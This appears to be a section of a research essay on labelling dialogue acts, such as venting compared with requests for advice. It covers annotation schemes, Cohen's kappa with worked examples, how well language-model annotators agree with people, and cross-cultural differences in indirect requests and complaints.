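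In *Coding Dialogs with the DAMSL Annotation Scheme*, Core and Allen argue that one label per utterance is too few. If one person says "let's finish the report today" and another says "okay", the reply shows understanding, accepts a plan and perhaps commits the second person to helping. DAMSL (Dialog Act Markup in Several Layers) therefore has separate layers of labels. Forward functions describe how an utterance affects what comes next, and include statements, requests for information, requests for action, offers and commitments. Backward functions describe how an utterance relates to what came before, and include accepting a proposal, showing understanding and answering a question.

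*Switchboard SWBD-DAMSL Shallow-Discourse-Function Annotation* (Jurafsky, Shriberg and Biasca, 1997) adapted DAMSL to 1,155 telephone conversations containing about 205,000 utterances. The labellers used 220 different tags, 130 of them fewer than ten times each, so the researchers grouped the tags into 42 classes. Each utterance belongs to only one class. The most common classes are statements that are not opinions (36%), backchannels such as "uh-huh" (19%) and opinions (13%).

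The MRDA scheme, used for the ICSI meeting corpus, is a compromise between giving each act one label and giving it many. *The ICSI Meeting Recorder Dialog Act (MRDA) Corpus* (Shriberg, Dhillon and colleagues) describes 75 research meetings in which every act has one of 11 general tags and any number of 39 specific ones. For example, the tags mark one speaker's "not unless you had a lot of time" as a statement, a partial rejection of what a colleague said, and a joke.

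Under the international standard ISO 24617-2, annotators label both the kind of communicative activity, called a dimension, and the act performed, called a communicative function. *Dialogue Act Annotation with the ISO 24617-2 Standard* (Bunt, Petukhova and colleagues, 2017) lists nine dimensions, including the task at hand, feedback about understanding, taking turns, managing time, and social obligations such as thanking. Communicative functions include "inform", "request" and "apology". Annotators can also add qualifiers for certainty, conditions and sentiment, and can link an answer to its question. For example, Anne asks Henry to take a meeting through some slides, and he replies, "Ehm... sure, just ordering my notes." The scheme can record four things he does in this reply: he takes the turn, stalls, accepts the request and explains the delay.

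### The message about the report, annotated

The table applies the Switchboard labels and the ISO standard to the message about the rewritten report.

| | "My manager rewrote my whole report again." | "I spent two weeks on it." |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard class | Statement, non-opinion | Statement, non-opinion |
| ISO dimension | Task | Task |
| ISO function | Inform | Inform |
| ISO sentiment qualifier | Annoyance | Annoyance |
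| ISO link between sentences (optional) | | Background to the complaint |

The Switchboard labels are the same whether the writer is venting, sharing news, asking for advice or asking who was right. Jurafsky and colleagues reserve "non-opinion" for personal matters on which the listener can't be an expert, and give "I get along well with my boss" as an example.

The ISO annotation also records that the writer is annoyed, although the standard lets annotators choose their own list of sentiments. This qualifier does not establish the message's purpose, because an annoyed person may still want advice. None of the functions that Bunt and colleagues list is for venting, complaining or consoling. An annotator who read the message as an indirect request for advice could enter "request", but the standard would not help anyone decide whether that reading was right. The current edition, ISO (2020),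 allows users to add functions for a particular application, so a developer could add "venting" and keep the rest. The organisation confirmed this edition in May 2026.

If the writer adds "Was she right?", the annotation changes under both schemes because the new sentence is a yes–no question. "Did she email you?" would get the same label, so requests for evaluation would also need a label of their own.

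### Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of messages to which two annotators give the same label. It can mislead, because annotators who both favour one label will often agree by chance. Carletta, in *Assessing agreement on classification tasks*, urged dialogue researchers to adopt the kappa statistic, which corrects for this. For two annotators, Cohen's kappa is

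κ = (P_o − P_e) / (1 − P_e).

P_o is the share of messages on which the annotators agree. P_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as in their actual annotations. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose two annotators each sort 200 messages into requests and everything else.

| | B says request | B says other | Total |
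|---|---|---|---|
| A says request | 165 | 15 | 180 |
| A says other | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Total | 180 | 20 | 200 |

The two annotators agree on 170 of 200 messages, or 85%. By chance, both would say "request" 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both would say "other" 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time, so P_e is 0.82. Kappa is therefore 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17.

The high raw agreement comes almost entirely from the requests. A labelled 20 messages as something other than a request, and B did the same for only five of them. An annotator who labelled every message a request would match A 90% of the time, more often than B does, but would have a kappa of 0. If half the messages had been requests, 85% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.70.

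Most people who open an assistant want it to do something, so venting and sharing are likely to be rare labels. Overall agreement could then look excellent even if annotators hardly ever agreed on those labels. In Core and Allen's study, annotators agreed 88% of the time on whether an utterance committed the speaker to an action, but the average kappa was only 0.15 because such commitments were rare.

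A sample with more of the rare cases gives a better test, though it makes raw agreement look worse. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) describes a check of how well GPT-4o-mini labels whether a chatbot completed what a user wanted. The sample had equal numbers of conversations that the model had marked completed, partly completed and not completed. Two researchers agreed with the model's labels on 52% and 39% of the conversations, with kappas of 0.29 and 0.12. Weighting the sample to match the real mix, in which incomplete conversations are uncommon, raised the estimated agreement to 72% and 81%. The researchers disagreed with each other mostly about conversations with no concrete task, such as those where a user just says "Hi".

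Kappa has no natural cut-off for acceptable agreement. Carletta and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the content analyst Klaus Krippendorff, who wanted at least 0.8 for firm conclusions and 0.67 for tentative ones. Medical researchers often use a more lenient scale that counts anything above 0.6 as "substantial", though its inventors called their bands "clearly arbitrary". Krippendorff also described an experiment in which English speakers sorted television characters into categories with complicated Dutch names and reached 0.44 on a related measure of agreement, so moderate agreement does not prove that annotators understand their labels.

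Kappa also doesn't measure accuracy, although Craggs and McGee Wood (2005), in *Evaluating Discourse and Dialogue Coding Schemes*, note that the Switchboard manual treats it as if it does. Suppose half of a set of messages are venting and half are requests for advice, and two annotators each label 80% of them correctly. If their mistakes are independent, they are both right 64% of the time and both wrong 4% of the time, so they agree on 68% of the messages and kappa is only 0.36. In the earlier example of 1,000 complaints, labels with that accuracy were still good enough to improve the assistant's replies. But if both annotators always make the same mistakes, perhaps because some requests for advice look like venting to everyone except the sender, kappa is 1 even though a fifth of the labels are wrong.

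### How well annotators have agreed

| Scheme | Material | Annotators | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Map Task | 563 moves in four dialogues | Four experienced coders | 0.83 |
| Map Task, from written instructions only | 139 moves in one dialogue | Three newcomers and one of the scheme's developers | 0.69 |
| DAMSL, main functions | 604 utterances in eight dialogues | Three undergraduates and a graduate student with informal training | 0.15 to 0.77 |
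| Switchboard | Telephone conversations | Eight linguistics graduate students | 0.80 |
| MRDA, six broad classes | Random excerpts from meetings | Three labellers | 0.80 |
| DIT++, the forerunner of ISO 24617-2, task functions | The DIAMOND dialogues | Average over pairs of annotators | 0.47 |
| ISO 24617-2, task functions | Quiz-game dialogues | Two trained annotators | 0.81 |

Experience and discussion seem to help coders agree. The experienced Map Task coders had all talked to the developers of the scheme, while the newcomers had only the instructions and a transcript. This comparison is the most relevant to preference data because a developer with thousands of raters has to rely heavily on written guidance. Two of the experienced coders also applied the scheme to a conversation in which a couple was buying an amplifier. Their kappa was 0.81 on 80 moves, but they never used three of the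 twelve labels, including the one for instructions.

Annotators agree more on broad distinctions than on fine ones. When the Map Task coders agreed that a move started an exchange, their kappa for whether it was a command, a statement or a question was 0.95. Their kappa for distinguishing among the types of move that offer new information was 0.75.

### Why annotators disagree

Annotators first have to agree on where one act ends and the next begins. Shriberg and colleagues give the example of "yeah I agree it's a hard decision". If both annotators cut after "yeah" but only one cuts after "I agree", one word in seven belongs to an utterance that both marked identically. MRDA's labellers agreed 66.5% of the time by this strict measure. Map Task coders did better, with a kappa of 0.92 for whether each gap between words was a boundary between moves. Typed messages remove part of the problem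 because their beginnings and ends are obvious, but a single message can still contain both a complaint and a question. Annotators can give such a message two labels instead of dividing it.

When annotators can give an utterance several labels, they also disagree about when to add one. Core and Allen discuss "it would be nice to have some light", which could be a remark, a request or both. DAMSL lets annotators mark both, but they did so inconsistently. Core and Allen treated statements of goals, such as "I have to get trains there by noon", as plain statements, though they admitted that this rule was "somewhat arbitrary". A developer would need a similar rule for "I wish I knew how to handle her".

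Some labels overlap less. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) sorts users' reactions to a chatbot's replies into positive feedback and four kinds of negative feedback, and only 5 of 443 labelled turns fitted more than one category. Kappa was 0.70 for a two-way label and 0.60 for the detailed categories. Annotators can therefore often tell when a user objects to a reply, and a developer could use these objections to correct an earlier guess about the user's purpose.

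Some categories have vague boundaries. Map Task coders most often confused ordinary yes–no questions with checks, in which the speaker already has some reason to believe the answer. To tell them apart, a coder has to judge what the speaker believed. When the researchers merged the two labels, kappa for the newcomers' test rose from 0.69 to 0.77.

The Switchboard labellers' trouble with opinions is a more worrying precedent. Jurafsky and colleagues separated opinions from other statements because listeners tend to answer opinions with opinions of their own and other statements with "uh-huh". But labellers found the distinction very hard to make, and it accounted for a large proportion of their disagreements. The researchers hadn't decided whether to keep it, and MRDA merged the two classes. Venting and sharing, like opinions and other statements, differ mainly in the replies they invite.

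Some disagreements between annotators are more serious than others. Bunt and colleagues report a weighted kappa that gives partial credit when two labels are closely related, such as "answer" and "confirm". This raises measured agreement on task functions in the DIAMOND dialogues from 0.47 to 0.71. For an assistant, it would make more sense to give credit when both labels call for the same reply.

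Missing context is another plausible cause, since written words lack tone of voice, but the evidence is mixed. Core and Allen found that hearing the recording sometimes helped. In *Characterizing Language Use in a Collaborative Situated Game* (Tomlin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), four annotators labelled 176 utterances by pairs of people playing the puzzle game Portal 2, first from the transcript and then with sound and video. Their agreement on what each utterance did (kappa) was 0.58 from the transcript and 0.56 with the recordings. The researchers suggest that the extra information gave annotators more room to interpret. The annotators had also already chosen labels from the transcript, which may have affected the result. Tone probably matters more for a complaint than for talk about a puzzle, so the result does not show that typed complaints are as clear as spoken ones.

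Annotators may also lack information that only the speaker has. In one of Core and Allen's dialogues, one person proposes sending a train through Corning, the other says "okay", and the first continues, "and on to Elmira". The "okay" may accept the plan, or it may only show that the listener is waiting to hear the rest. Core and Allen say that annotators would sometimes have to read the speaker's mind to decide. The choice also changes the labels in at least two other parts of the scheme.

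### Disagreement as error and as information

Researchers often treat disagreement between annotators as error and improve the instructions. McNichols, Ikram and Lan (2025) did this in *The StudyChat Dataset* for messages that students on an AI course sent to a chatbot. Two annotators labelled 150 messages, discussed their disagreements and revised the instructions until kappa reached 0.91 for eight broad categories. When two more people labelled the same messages from the finished instructions, average agreement among the four was 0.74. On 154 new messages, without further discussion, it fell to 0.58.

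The researchers attributed the last drop in agreement to new messages that could fit several labels. Their revisions had settled the cases they knew about, but students kept sending others. A developer who reports only the agreement reached after discussion will therefore overestimate how reliable the labels are on new messages.

Alternatively, a developer can keep the annotators' differing labels as information. If three of five annotators think the message about the report is venting and two think it is a request for advice, a majority vote discards the two minority labels. Keeping all five gives the assistant a rough measure of uncertainty to use in choosing its reply. Core and Allen considered adding labels for ambiguous cases but worried that more choices would cause more disagreement. Their alternative was to count an "okay" as acceptance unless the speakers later rejected or questioned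 the plan. This rule makes the labels consistent by assuming acceptance in doubtful cases.

Disagreement is only worth keeping if it reflects different readings of the message rather than carelessness. As with preference data, asking the same person twice can help tell these apart. Carletta and colleagues had coders mark the start of each "game", a series of moves that serves one purpose. Different coders agreed on only 70% of the starting points, but when the most experienced coder repeated one dialogue two months later, she agreed with herself on 90%. She evidently had a stable way of reading the conversation that others did not fully share. The researchers proposed writing down the distinctions she used, which is sensible for a map task, but for complaints another annotator's stable reading might be just as reasonable.

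Even then, the split among annotators shows how clear the message is to readers like them, not the probability that the sender was venting. Finding out how often those readers are right requires answers from senders.

### Language models as annotators

Hand-labelling is slow. Switchboard's labellers took about half an hour to label each five-minute conversation, and MRDA's took about three hours for ten minutes of a meeting. Researchers now often label a sample themselves, test a language model against it and use the model to label the rest.

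Recent studies report how well dialogue act annotation works for ordinary dialogue. *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* (2025) compares a model with two human coders. *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* (2025) makes the same comparison for a new set of categories, using the same definitions for people and models. *DigitalCoach* (2026) studies sessions in which one person teaches another to use software.

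Other researchers have labelled conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) uses codes such as users' suicidal or violent thoughts. In *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), Chu, Wu and colleagues label both users' messages to companion chatbots and GPT-4.1 and the replies. They sort the users' messages into five categories: distress with an outside cause, inner distress, seeking help, expressing a significant belief, and none of these.

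| Source | Sample | Agreement between people | Agreement between model and people |
|---|---|---|---|
| *LLM-Assisted Automated Deductive Coding of Dialogue Data* | Test set of dialogues | 0.95 | 0.87 to 0.88 |
| *Multilingual Dialogue Generation and Localization with Dialogue Act Scripting* | 105 turns | 0.84 | 0.77 to 0.82 (GPT-4o) |
| *DigitalCoach* | 200 utterances | 0.79 | 0.69 (GPT-5.4) |
| Chu and colleagues | 300 exchanges | 0.66 | 0.59 and 0.70 (Gemini 3 Flash) |
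| *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* | 560 messages | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| McNichols and colleagues, broad labels | 154 messages | 0.58 | 0.58 (GPT-4.1) |
| Tomlin and colleagues, function in the dialogue | 176 utterances | 0.58 | 0.28 (GPT-4o) |

All the figures are versions of kappa, but the mix of labels differs between studies, so small differences between rows mean little. Models came close to human agreement except in the puzzle game. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 are old models by now, and newer ones may well do better. But where people agree at only 0.6, the problem is the lack of a clear standard, and a better model can't fix that by matching the annotators more closely.

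In the three studies of chatbot conversations, agreement between people ranges from 0.58 to 0.66, lower than for most of the older schemes. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) gives a similar impression, though it doesn't correct for chance. Averaged over labels for topics, relationships and other features of ChatGPT conversations, people agreed 83.8% of the time and the model was right 76.8% of the time. The researchers describe many of the labels as highly subjective.

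Models also agree with human annotators more on broad classes than on fine ones. *Leveraging Speech Acts for Low-Data and Cross-Domain Conversation Derailment Forecasting* (2026) compares a model's labels with one researcher's on 85 sentences. Kappa was 0.53 for 51 detailed speech acts and 0.88 for five classes close to Searle's. But classes that broad are too coarse to specify an assistant's behaviour.

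An average can also hide a category that a model mostly misses. Chu and colleagues found that Gemini detected only about a third of the replies in which a chatbot pushed back, set a boundary or referred the user elsewhere, though it was usually right when it applied that label. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* shows the opposite error, in which a model flags messages that don't fit the label. Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for violent thoughts and confirmed 82 of 133. For suicidal thoughts, they confirmed 69 of 81. Checking only flagged messages can't show how many the model missed, and that number matters most if a specification makes an exception to its rule on venting for people at risk.

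Asking a model the same question repeatedly gives some idea of its uncertainty. In *Learning LLM Preference over Intra-Dialogue Pairs*, Liu, Kong and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3 Sonnet judge up to 30 times whether each utterance expressed an intent, such as a question or complaint, and used the share of positive answers as a score. The average gap between the scores and the true rates fell from 0.22 with one answer to 0.17 with 30. The researchers suggest that this improvement is modest because a model's errors cluster in situations that its instructions do not mention, so it may make the same mistake every time. For example, if the instructions never mention people who complain without wanting help, the model could label such a complaint a request all 30 times.

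### From recorded speech to venting and seeking evaluation

The high agreement on recorded speech comes mostly from talk unlike the messages people send to an assistant. Nearly a fifth of the Switchboard utterances are backchannels, which are easy to recognise and users have no reason to type. Requests for action make up only 0.4%. The labellers had a tag for sympathetic comments, such as "I'm sorry to hear about that", but used it only 19 times. In Core and Allen's test, annotators marked just three exclamations. A kappa of 0.8 on such material shows that trained people can label acts consistently, but it provides almost no evidence of how well they would agree on complaints.

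Explicit requests for an evaluation should transfer fairly well, because "Is this any good?" is a question and people are very good at telling questions from statements. McNichols and colleagues already have a similar category, for students who want the chatbot to verify their code, report or output. GPT-4.1 placed 647 of the 16,851 student messages there and 3,028 in a category for context, such as pasted code, error messages or assignment text. A student who pastes code without a question may want a verdict, a repair or an explanation. An annotator can label the message "context" without guessing which, but the assistant still has to guess when it responds.

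Chu and colleagues provide the closest evidence on venting. The message about the report would probably count as distress with an outside cause, while a request for advice on handling the manager would count as seeking help. Their kappa of 0.66 covers both the users' messages and the chatbots' replies. When they allowed each annotator a second label and counted any overlap as agreement, the figure reached as much as 0.81. They attribute the difference mainly to overlap between kinds of reply, such as reassurance and warmth, which suggests that the users' messages were easier to label. But the "distress" label describes how someone feels, so it doesn't show what they want.

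Feelings can be hard to label without clear instructions. Bunt and colleagues report a test in which four untrained undergraduates marked the sentiment of utterances in recorded meetings. Pairwise agreement among three of them was 0.60 to 0.70, but only 0.25 to 0.36 between each of them and the fourth. Some annotators marked everything without a clear feeling as "neutral", while others left it blank. An instruction about blanks would presumably have prevented much of the disagreement. A guideline for labelling venting would similarly need a rule for complaints made in a flat tone.

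All these studies compare annotators with other annotators or with models. Researchers could test act labels better by asking people what they want when they send a message, then checking whether annotators who read only the conversation can identify it. They would need enough messages with rare purposes. If one message in fifty is venting, a random sample of 500 will contain about ten such messages, and changing a single label would move the success rate for venting by about ten percentage points. Researchers could instead recruit people who have just complained to an assistant, measure agreement on those messages separately, and weight the results by how common such messages are in ordinary use.

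## How indirectness differs between languages and cultures

A request that sounds courteous in one language can sound cold or odd in another, and a remark that one community takes as a hint may be heard as ordinary conversation elsewhere. Annotators and assistants that have learned one community's habits can therefore misread people from another. Linguists have studied these differences mostly in requests and mostly through theories of politeness.

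### Face and the weight of a request

In *Politeness*, Brown and Levinson (1987) describe striking parallels in how speakers of different languages phrase what they say, and explain them by a shared concern for "face". Negative face is a person's wish to act without interference, and positive face is the wish for others' approval. Criticism threatens the hearer's positive face. Requests threaten their negative face, and so does advice, because it presses them towards a course of action. On this theory, unwanted tips about a difficult manager threaten the user's negative face as well as wasting their time.

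Speakers soften an act more when it threatens face more. Brown and Levinson write the weight of an act x as

W_x = D(S, H) + P(H, S) + R_x.

D is the social distance between speaker and hearer, P is the hearer's power over the speaker, and R is how large an imposition the act is in that culture. Suppose each runs from 1 to 5. Borrowing a pen from a close colleague might weigh 1 + 1 + 1 = 3, and asking the same colleague to read a long report tonight might weigh 1 + 1 + 4 = 6. Asking a director the speaker has barely met to read it might weigh 4 + 5 + 4 = 13. As the weight rises, the theory predicts a shift from plain imperatives to softened requests, then to hints, and finally to saying nothing.

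An assistant has no power over its users, and their requests don't take up its free time, so the theory predicts that they will ask it for things bluntly. Someone who wanted advice about the rewritten report would have little reason to disguise the request, so a bare complaint would probably be just a complaint. This is in tension with the idea that people treat assistants as a service and complain to them to get help. Both may be partly right, since requests could be very common while disguised requests are rare. People may also carry their habits over to machines without reconsidering how much politeness a machine needs.

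Brown and Levinson wrote that the application of their principles "differs systematically across cultures", and also between groups within a culture (quoted in Leech and Larina's *Politeness: West and East*). Thomas Holtgraves and Joong-Nam Yang's *Interpersonal underpinnings of request strategies* (1992) supports this with experiments in which Koreans adjusted the politeness of their requests to the relationship more than Americans did. One way to express this in the formula is to give D and P larger multipliers for Koreans. An outsider who saw only the wording of a request would then misjudge the size of the favour.

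### The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project

The Cross-Cultural Speech Act Realization Project, the largest early attempt to measure such differences, collected requests and apologies in the 1980s. *Cross-cultural pragmatics* (Blum-Kulka, House and Kasper, 1989) brought together the project's studies. Indiana University lists the project's speakers as coming from the United States, Australia, England, Canada, Denmark, Germany and Israel, and the comparisons also include Argentinian Spanish.

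The researchers used a discourse completion test, a questionnaire in which respondents read about a situation and fill a gap in a short dialogue. In one situation, a student, Larry, has left the shared kitchen in a mess after his party. His flatmate John has guests coming to dinner and needs to start cooking. The respondent writes what John says, and the printed dialogue continues with Larry agreeing to clean up. Because everyone gets the same situation and ending, differences in the answers should reflect differences in how people ask.

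The researchers then placed the central part of each request on a nine-step scale, from most to least direct. The examples below show how someone in the kitchen might word a request at each step.

| Step | Name | What John might say | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mood derivable | "Clean up the kitchen." | Direct |
| 2 | Explicit performative | "I'm asking you to clean up the kitchen." | Direct |
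| 3 | Hedged performative | "I must ask you to clean up the kitchen." | Direct |
| 4 | Locution derivable | "You'll have to clean up the kitchen." | Direct |
| 5 | Want statement | "I'd like you to clean up the kitchen." | Direct |
| 6 | Suggestory formula | "How about cleaning up?" | Conventionally indirect |
| 7 | Query preparatory | "Could you clean up the kitchen, please?" | Conventionally indirect |
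| 8 | Strong hint | "The kitchen is still a mess." | Non-conventionally indirect |
| 9 | Mild hint | "My guests will be here at seven." | Non-conventionally indirect |

Step 7 is named after Searle's preparatory conditions because the speaker asks about one of them, such as the hearer's ability to do the job. But the project defines "direct" differently from Searle. He treats "I want you to do it" as an indirect request, while Blum-Kulka and her colleagues call it direct because they measure how plainly the words reveal the speaker's intention. Anyone building a dataset with a column marked "indirect" would need to state which definition it uses.

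The project's main result was that speakers of every language studied used conventionally indirect requests most and hints least (Rose 1992, *Method and scope in cross-cultural speech act research*). Conventionally indirect forms made up over half the requests in Hebrew and Argentinian Spanish and a much larger share in Australian English, according to *request strategies across languages* (2013), a blog summary of the findings. *Australian English Requests*, from CARLA, a language research centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that 90% of the Australians' requests were indirect, counting hints. The Argentinian sample was small, and the project's researchers wanted a larger one to confirm its results.

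The Australians also added more softening words, as in "I was wondering if you could possibly present your paper next week". CARLA warns that this does not make them more polite than anyone else. A routine phrase may show only what people there usually say.

On this scale, the message about the rewritten report could be at most a hint. Hints were rare in every language, but such messages may still often be requests. An assistant needs to know how often people who complain want something. The test can't measure this because it required everyone to make a request, so it measured only how often people who want something choose to hint.

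### Why the most indirect request is not the most polite

In 1983 the linguist Geoffrey Leech argued that a more indirect request tends to be more polite because it leaves the hearer freer to refuse. Codreanu and Debu (2025) cite both this view and Shoshana Blum-Kulka's objection to it, and they word one request for lecture notes at eight levels of directness.

In *Indirectness and Politeness in Requests*, Blum-Kulka asked speakers of Hebrew and English to rate requests for indirectness and politeness. They rated hints the most indirect, with averages of 7.1 in Hebrew and 6.4 in English. Conventionally indirect requests, such as those beginning "Could you", averaged 3.0 and 2.7, much closer to the direct end, but both groups rated them the most polite. Blum-Kulka argues that a hint burdens the hearer with working out what the speaker wants, while "Could you" seems indirect but spares the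 hearer that work.

When she showed people "can you open the window" without context, half judged that it could be either a question or a request. Once she added "please", everyone agreed that it was a request. A single word removed the doubt in both languages, so annotation guidelines should list such words for each language they cover.

Israelis rated hints less polite than Americans did, which Blum-Kulka connects with the high value Hebrew speakers place on *dugri*, or straight talk. People associate *dugri* with sincerity and solidarity, and it allows a speaker to set aside concern for face for a while. She leaves open whether cultures differ in how much they value clarity or whether clarity is part of politeness everywhere. Her ratings cover only two languages, too few to settle the question.

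Differences in indirectness also affect how users interpret an assistant's own wording. If a user asks whether a report is good and the assistant thinks the second half is weak, it could reply, "You might want to take another look at the second half." One reader might take this as a tactful verdict, while another might find it evasive. A specification that requires honest evaluation therefore can't assume that a hint is enough to convey one.

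### Polish imperatives and Japanese verb forms

English speakers avoid the imperative to an unusual degree. In *Different cultures, different languages, different speech acts. Polish vs. English*, Wierzbicka shows that they restrict it heavily and rely on questions and conditionals, while Polish speakers do not. In Polish, "Podaj mi sól, proszę" ("Pass me the salt, please") is an ordinary polite request, and the question form is less common and more formal. Wierzbicka argues that theorists had mistaken English habits for universal principles of politeness. She suggests that directness is a sign of closeness in Slavonic cultures.

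Ogiermann, in *Politeness and in-directness across cultures*, finds that conventionally indirect requests are the most frequent kind in English and German, and examines the greater role of direct requests in Polish and Russian. German is thus grouped with English, although Germans have a reputation for bluntness among English speakers. Chalupnik, in *realisation of requests and criticisms in polish and british english*, notes the charge that Brown and Levinson were ethnocentric but still uses their framework, because much of the later comparative work would have been impossible without it. That seems fair, since Brown and Levinson's categories can describe Polish requests even if their ranking of politeness doesn't fit them.

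Japanese raises a deeper difficulty for formulas that explain politeness by the weight of an imposition. In *Reexamination of the universality of face* (1988), Yoshiko Matsumoto discusses "yoroshiku onegaishimasu", which people say when they meet and roughly means "please treat me well". It is literally a direct request and an imposition, but Japanese speakers hear it as deferential because the speaker acknowledges depending on the other person. Matsumoto also points out that a Japanese speaker can't even say "Today is Saturday" without choosing a verb form that reflects the relationship. That sentence imposes nothing on anyone, so such a formula can't explain the choice.

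In *Formal forms and discernment* (1989), Sachiko Ide calls this kind of politeness *wakimae*, or discernment. The speaker recognises what the situation requires and uses the expected form, instead of choosing a strategy to get something. A polite Japanese verb form is therefore evidence of how the writer sees the relationship, but poor evidence that the writer is making a request. Annotators used to English, where extra politeness often accompanies a request for a favour, could easily get this wrong.

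Hearers may also differ in how much they expect to infer. Kuraya, comparing requests in Japanese and English, suggests that English speakers feel responsible for making themselves understood, while Japanese speakers leave more for the hearer to work out. *Styles of language use* (Holtgraves, 1997) measured something similar with a questionnaire that asked people how often they speak indirectly and how often they look for indirect meanings in what others say. Koreans scored higher than Americans on both. These are self-reports, and people may describe the norm they admire, but the questionnaire separates two habits that need not occur together. An assistant could misread a user's hints, and a user could also read a hint into a reply that contains none.

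### Whether the categories themselves are universal

All of this assumes that a request is the same act everywhere and that only its wording changes. The anthropologist Michelle Rosaldo, who had lived with the Ilongot people of the northern Philippines, denied that Searle's categories are culturally neutral. In *The things we do with words* (1982), she argued that he takes promising as his model and therefore treats speech as the act of an individual whose sincerity is what counts. By her account, the Ilongot had no act that matched promising. Commands were central to their talk, and she described them as expressing duties between kin, or between older and younger people, more than anyone's private wishes.

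Searle has a partial answer, since his classes could be right even if a community lacks a word for one of them, or even the practice. An Ilongot command is still an attempt to get someone to do something, so it has the point of a directive. But Searle, like Bach and Harnish, defines directives partly by the speaker's desire. If a young man fetches water because of what he owes an elder, neither account describes the command very well. Singh's definitions for software agents, which rely on public commitments, might fit it better.

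The objection is stronger against finer labels. Wierzbicka (1985), in *A semantic metalanguage for a crosscultural comparison of speech acts*, holds that a society's everyday names for speech acts are specific to its culture and reveal its most typical routines. "Venting" is a likely example, and is probably much harder to translate than "request". The English word implies that a feeling is like pressure, harmful if it stays inside, and that letting it out is enough. A literal translation may lose this idea, and speakers of the other language may not recognise the idea even if the translation keeps it.

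### Complaints and troubles

Researchers have studied complaints less than requests, and much of their work concerns complaints made to the person responsible. Diana Boxer's *Complaining and Commiserating* (1993) is more relevant to assistants because it deals with complaints made to a listener who is not to blame, such as the message about the report. In the American conversations she recorded, commiseration was the most common response.

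A complaint usually both blames someone and shows that the speaker has suffered. If it only blames, it can sound like criticism, as Derek Edwards observes in *Moaning, whinging and laughing* (2005). A speaker who describes suffering without blaming anyone is doing the kind of troubles-telling that Jefferson studied. In the message about the report, "My manager rewrote my whole report again" expresses most of the blame, and "I spent two weeks on it" shows the suffering. Annotators could mark blame and suffering separately, which would be easier than deciding at once whether the whole message is venting.

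It can even be unclear whom a speaker is blaming. Skogmyr Marian, Nilsson and Norrby (2023) discuss a complaint about a restaurant that could be aimed at the owner or at the member of the party who picked the place. The people at the table have to settle this together as they talk, but an assistant can usually ask only one of the people involved.

Shelley Taylor and colleagues, in *Culture and social support* (2004), found that Koreans, and Asians and Asian Americans in the United States, reported turning to others for support in times of trouble less than European Americans did. Worries about burdening or disrupting their relationships helped explain the difference. The study doesn't show how people would treat an assistant. Those who seldom complain to friends might complain to it more freely, because it has no relationship to disrupt, or they might prefer not to put the trouble into words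 at all.

The preferred reply may differ too. Yulia Chentsova-Dutton and Alexandra Vaughn's *Let Me Tell You What to Do* (2012) compared Russians with European Americans and found that the Russians gave advice more readily. If advice from a friend is a normal way to show concern, then the rule "acknowledge, and hold back advice until the user asks" suits only some communities. A Russian speaker who received two sentences of sympathy might reasonably wonder why the assistant hadn't tried to help. But people who readily give advice don't necessarily like getting it, and advice from a machine doesn't show the concern that advice from a friend can.

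### How far to trust the comparisons

A discourse completion test records what people write when a researcher tells them to make a request. They can't negotiate or stay silent, and nothing depends on the answer. In a real kitchen, Larry might ask how soon the guests are coming, and John might start washing up noisily. Leslie Beebe and Martha Clark Cummings compared written refusals with refusals over the telephone in *Natural speech act data versus written questionnaire data* (1996). The written answers contained much the same formulas, but they were shorter and less emotional. The test is therefore better at showing which forms people know than how a conversation would go.

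The gap can distort a comparison between countries as well as reduce its detail. Rose extended the project's approach to Japanese, and in *On the validity of discourse completion tests in non-Western contexts* (1994) reported results from two kinds of questionnaire. When Japanese respondents had to write a request, they were more direct than Americans. When they picked from a list of options, they chose hinting or silence more often than Americans did. The written requests alone would have led to nearly the opposite conclusion about Japanese indirectness.

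Recorded conversations avoid these problems but are harder to compare, since no two people are in quite the same situation. Role-plays are a compromise that lets researchers set the scene and leaves room for negotiation, although the participants know the situation isn't real. Researchers still use written tests. *Troubles-talk* (Bersier, Mazzarella and Zufferey, 2025) reports two experiments that used a written test to study how French speakers make and answer criticisms.

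The test's reliance on written answers matters less for assistants, because a message to a chatbot is also typed, often stands alone, and gets no reaction until the writer has finished. In these respects, a written answer resembles such a message more closely than a recorded conversation does. The bigger problem is that the test tells people what their message should achieve. A better version for this proposal would describe the trouble with the manager, let people type whatever they liked to an assistant, and then ask them what they had wanted from it.

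National averages also leave out a lot of variation. Leimkuhler's thesis on how people perceive requests in Spanish cites a 2005 study by María Elena Placencia of how customers order things in Quito and Madrid. Customers in Quito used more indirect forms, more softening and the formal *usted*. Both groups speak Spanish, so a single rule for Spanish-speaking users would misjudge at least one of them. In *English Politeness and Class*, Mills asks whether anyone can describe English politeness as a whole.

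Rank and setting can matter as much as nationality. Hofweber found that people who use English as a common language mostly made direct requests in business emails, apparently because they wanted to get the job done. Senders with more power in the company were more direct than those with less, though this depended on their gender and linguistic background. The Cross-Cultural Project relied heavily on students, who seldom have authority over others.

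People also carry habits from one language into another. Leimkuhler describes American students in Spain who asked for things with "puedo tener", a literal translation of "can I have" that sounds unnatural in Spanish. A Polish speaker might likewise type bare imperatives in English, and an assistant that interpreted them by English norms would mistake Polish manners for irritation.

### When only the cues differ

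In the simpler case, people in two communities perform the same acts but signal them differently. Suppose that in each community 300 people want advice about a manager and 100 are venting. In both, 60% of those venting send a complaint with no question. Among those who want advice, 8% send one in community A and 30% in community B, where people hint more.

| | Wanted advice and sent a bare complaint | Vented and sent a bare complaint | Share of bare complaints that seek advice |
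|---|---|---|---|
| Community A | 24 | 60 | 29% |
| Community B | 90 | 60 | 60% |

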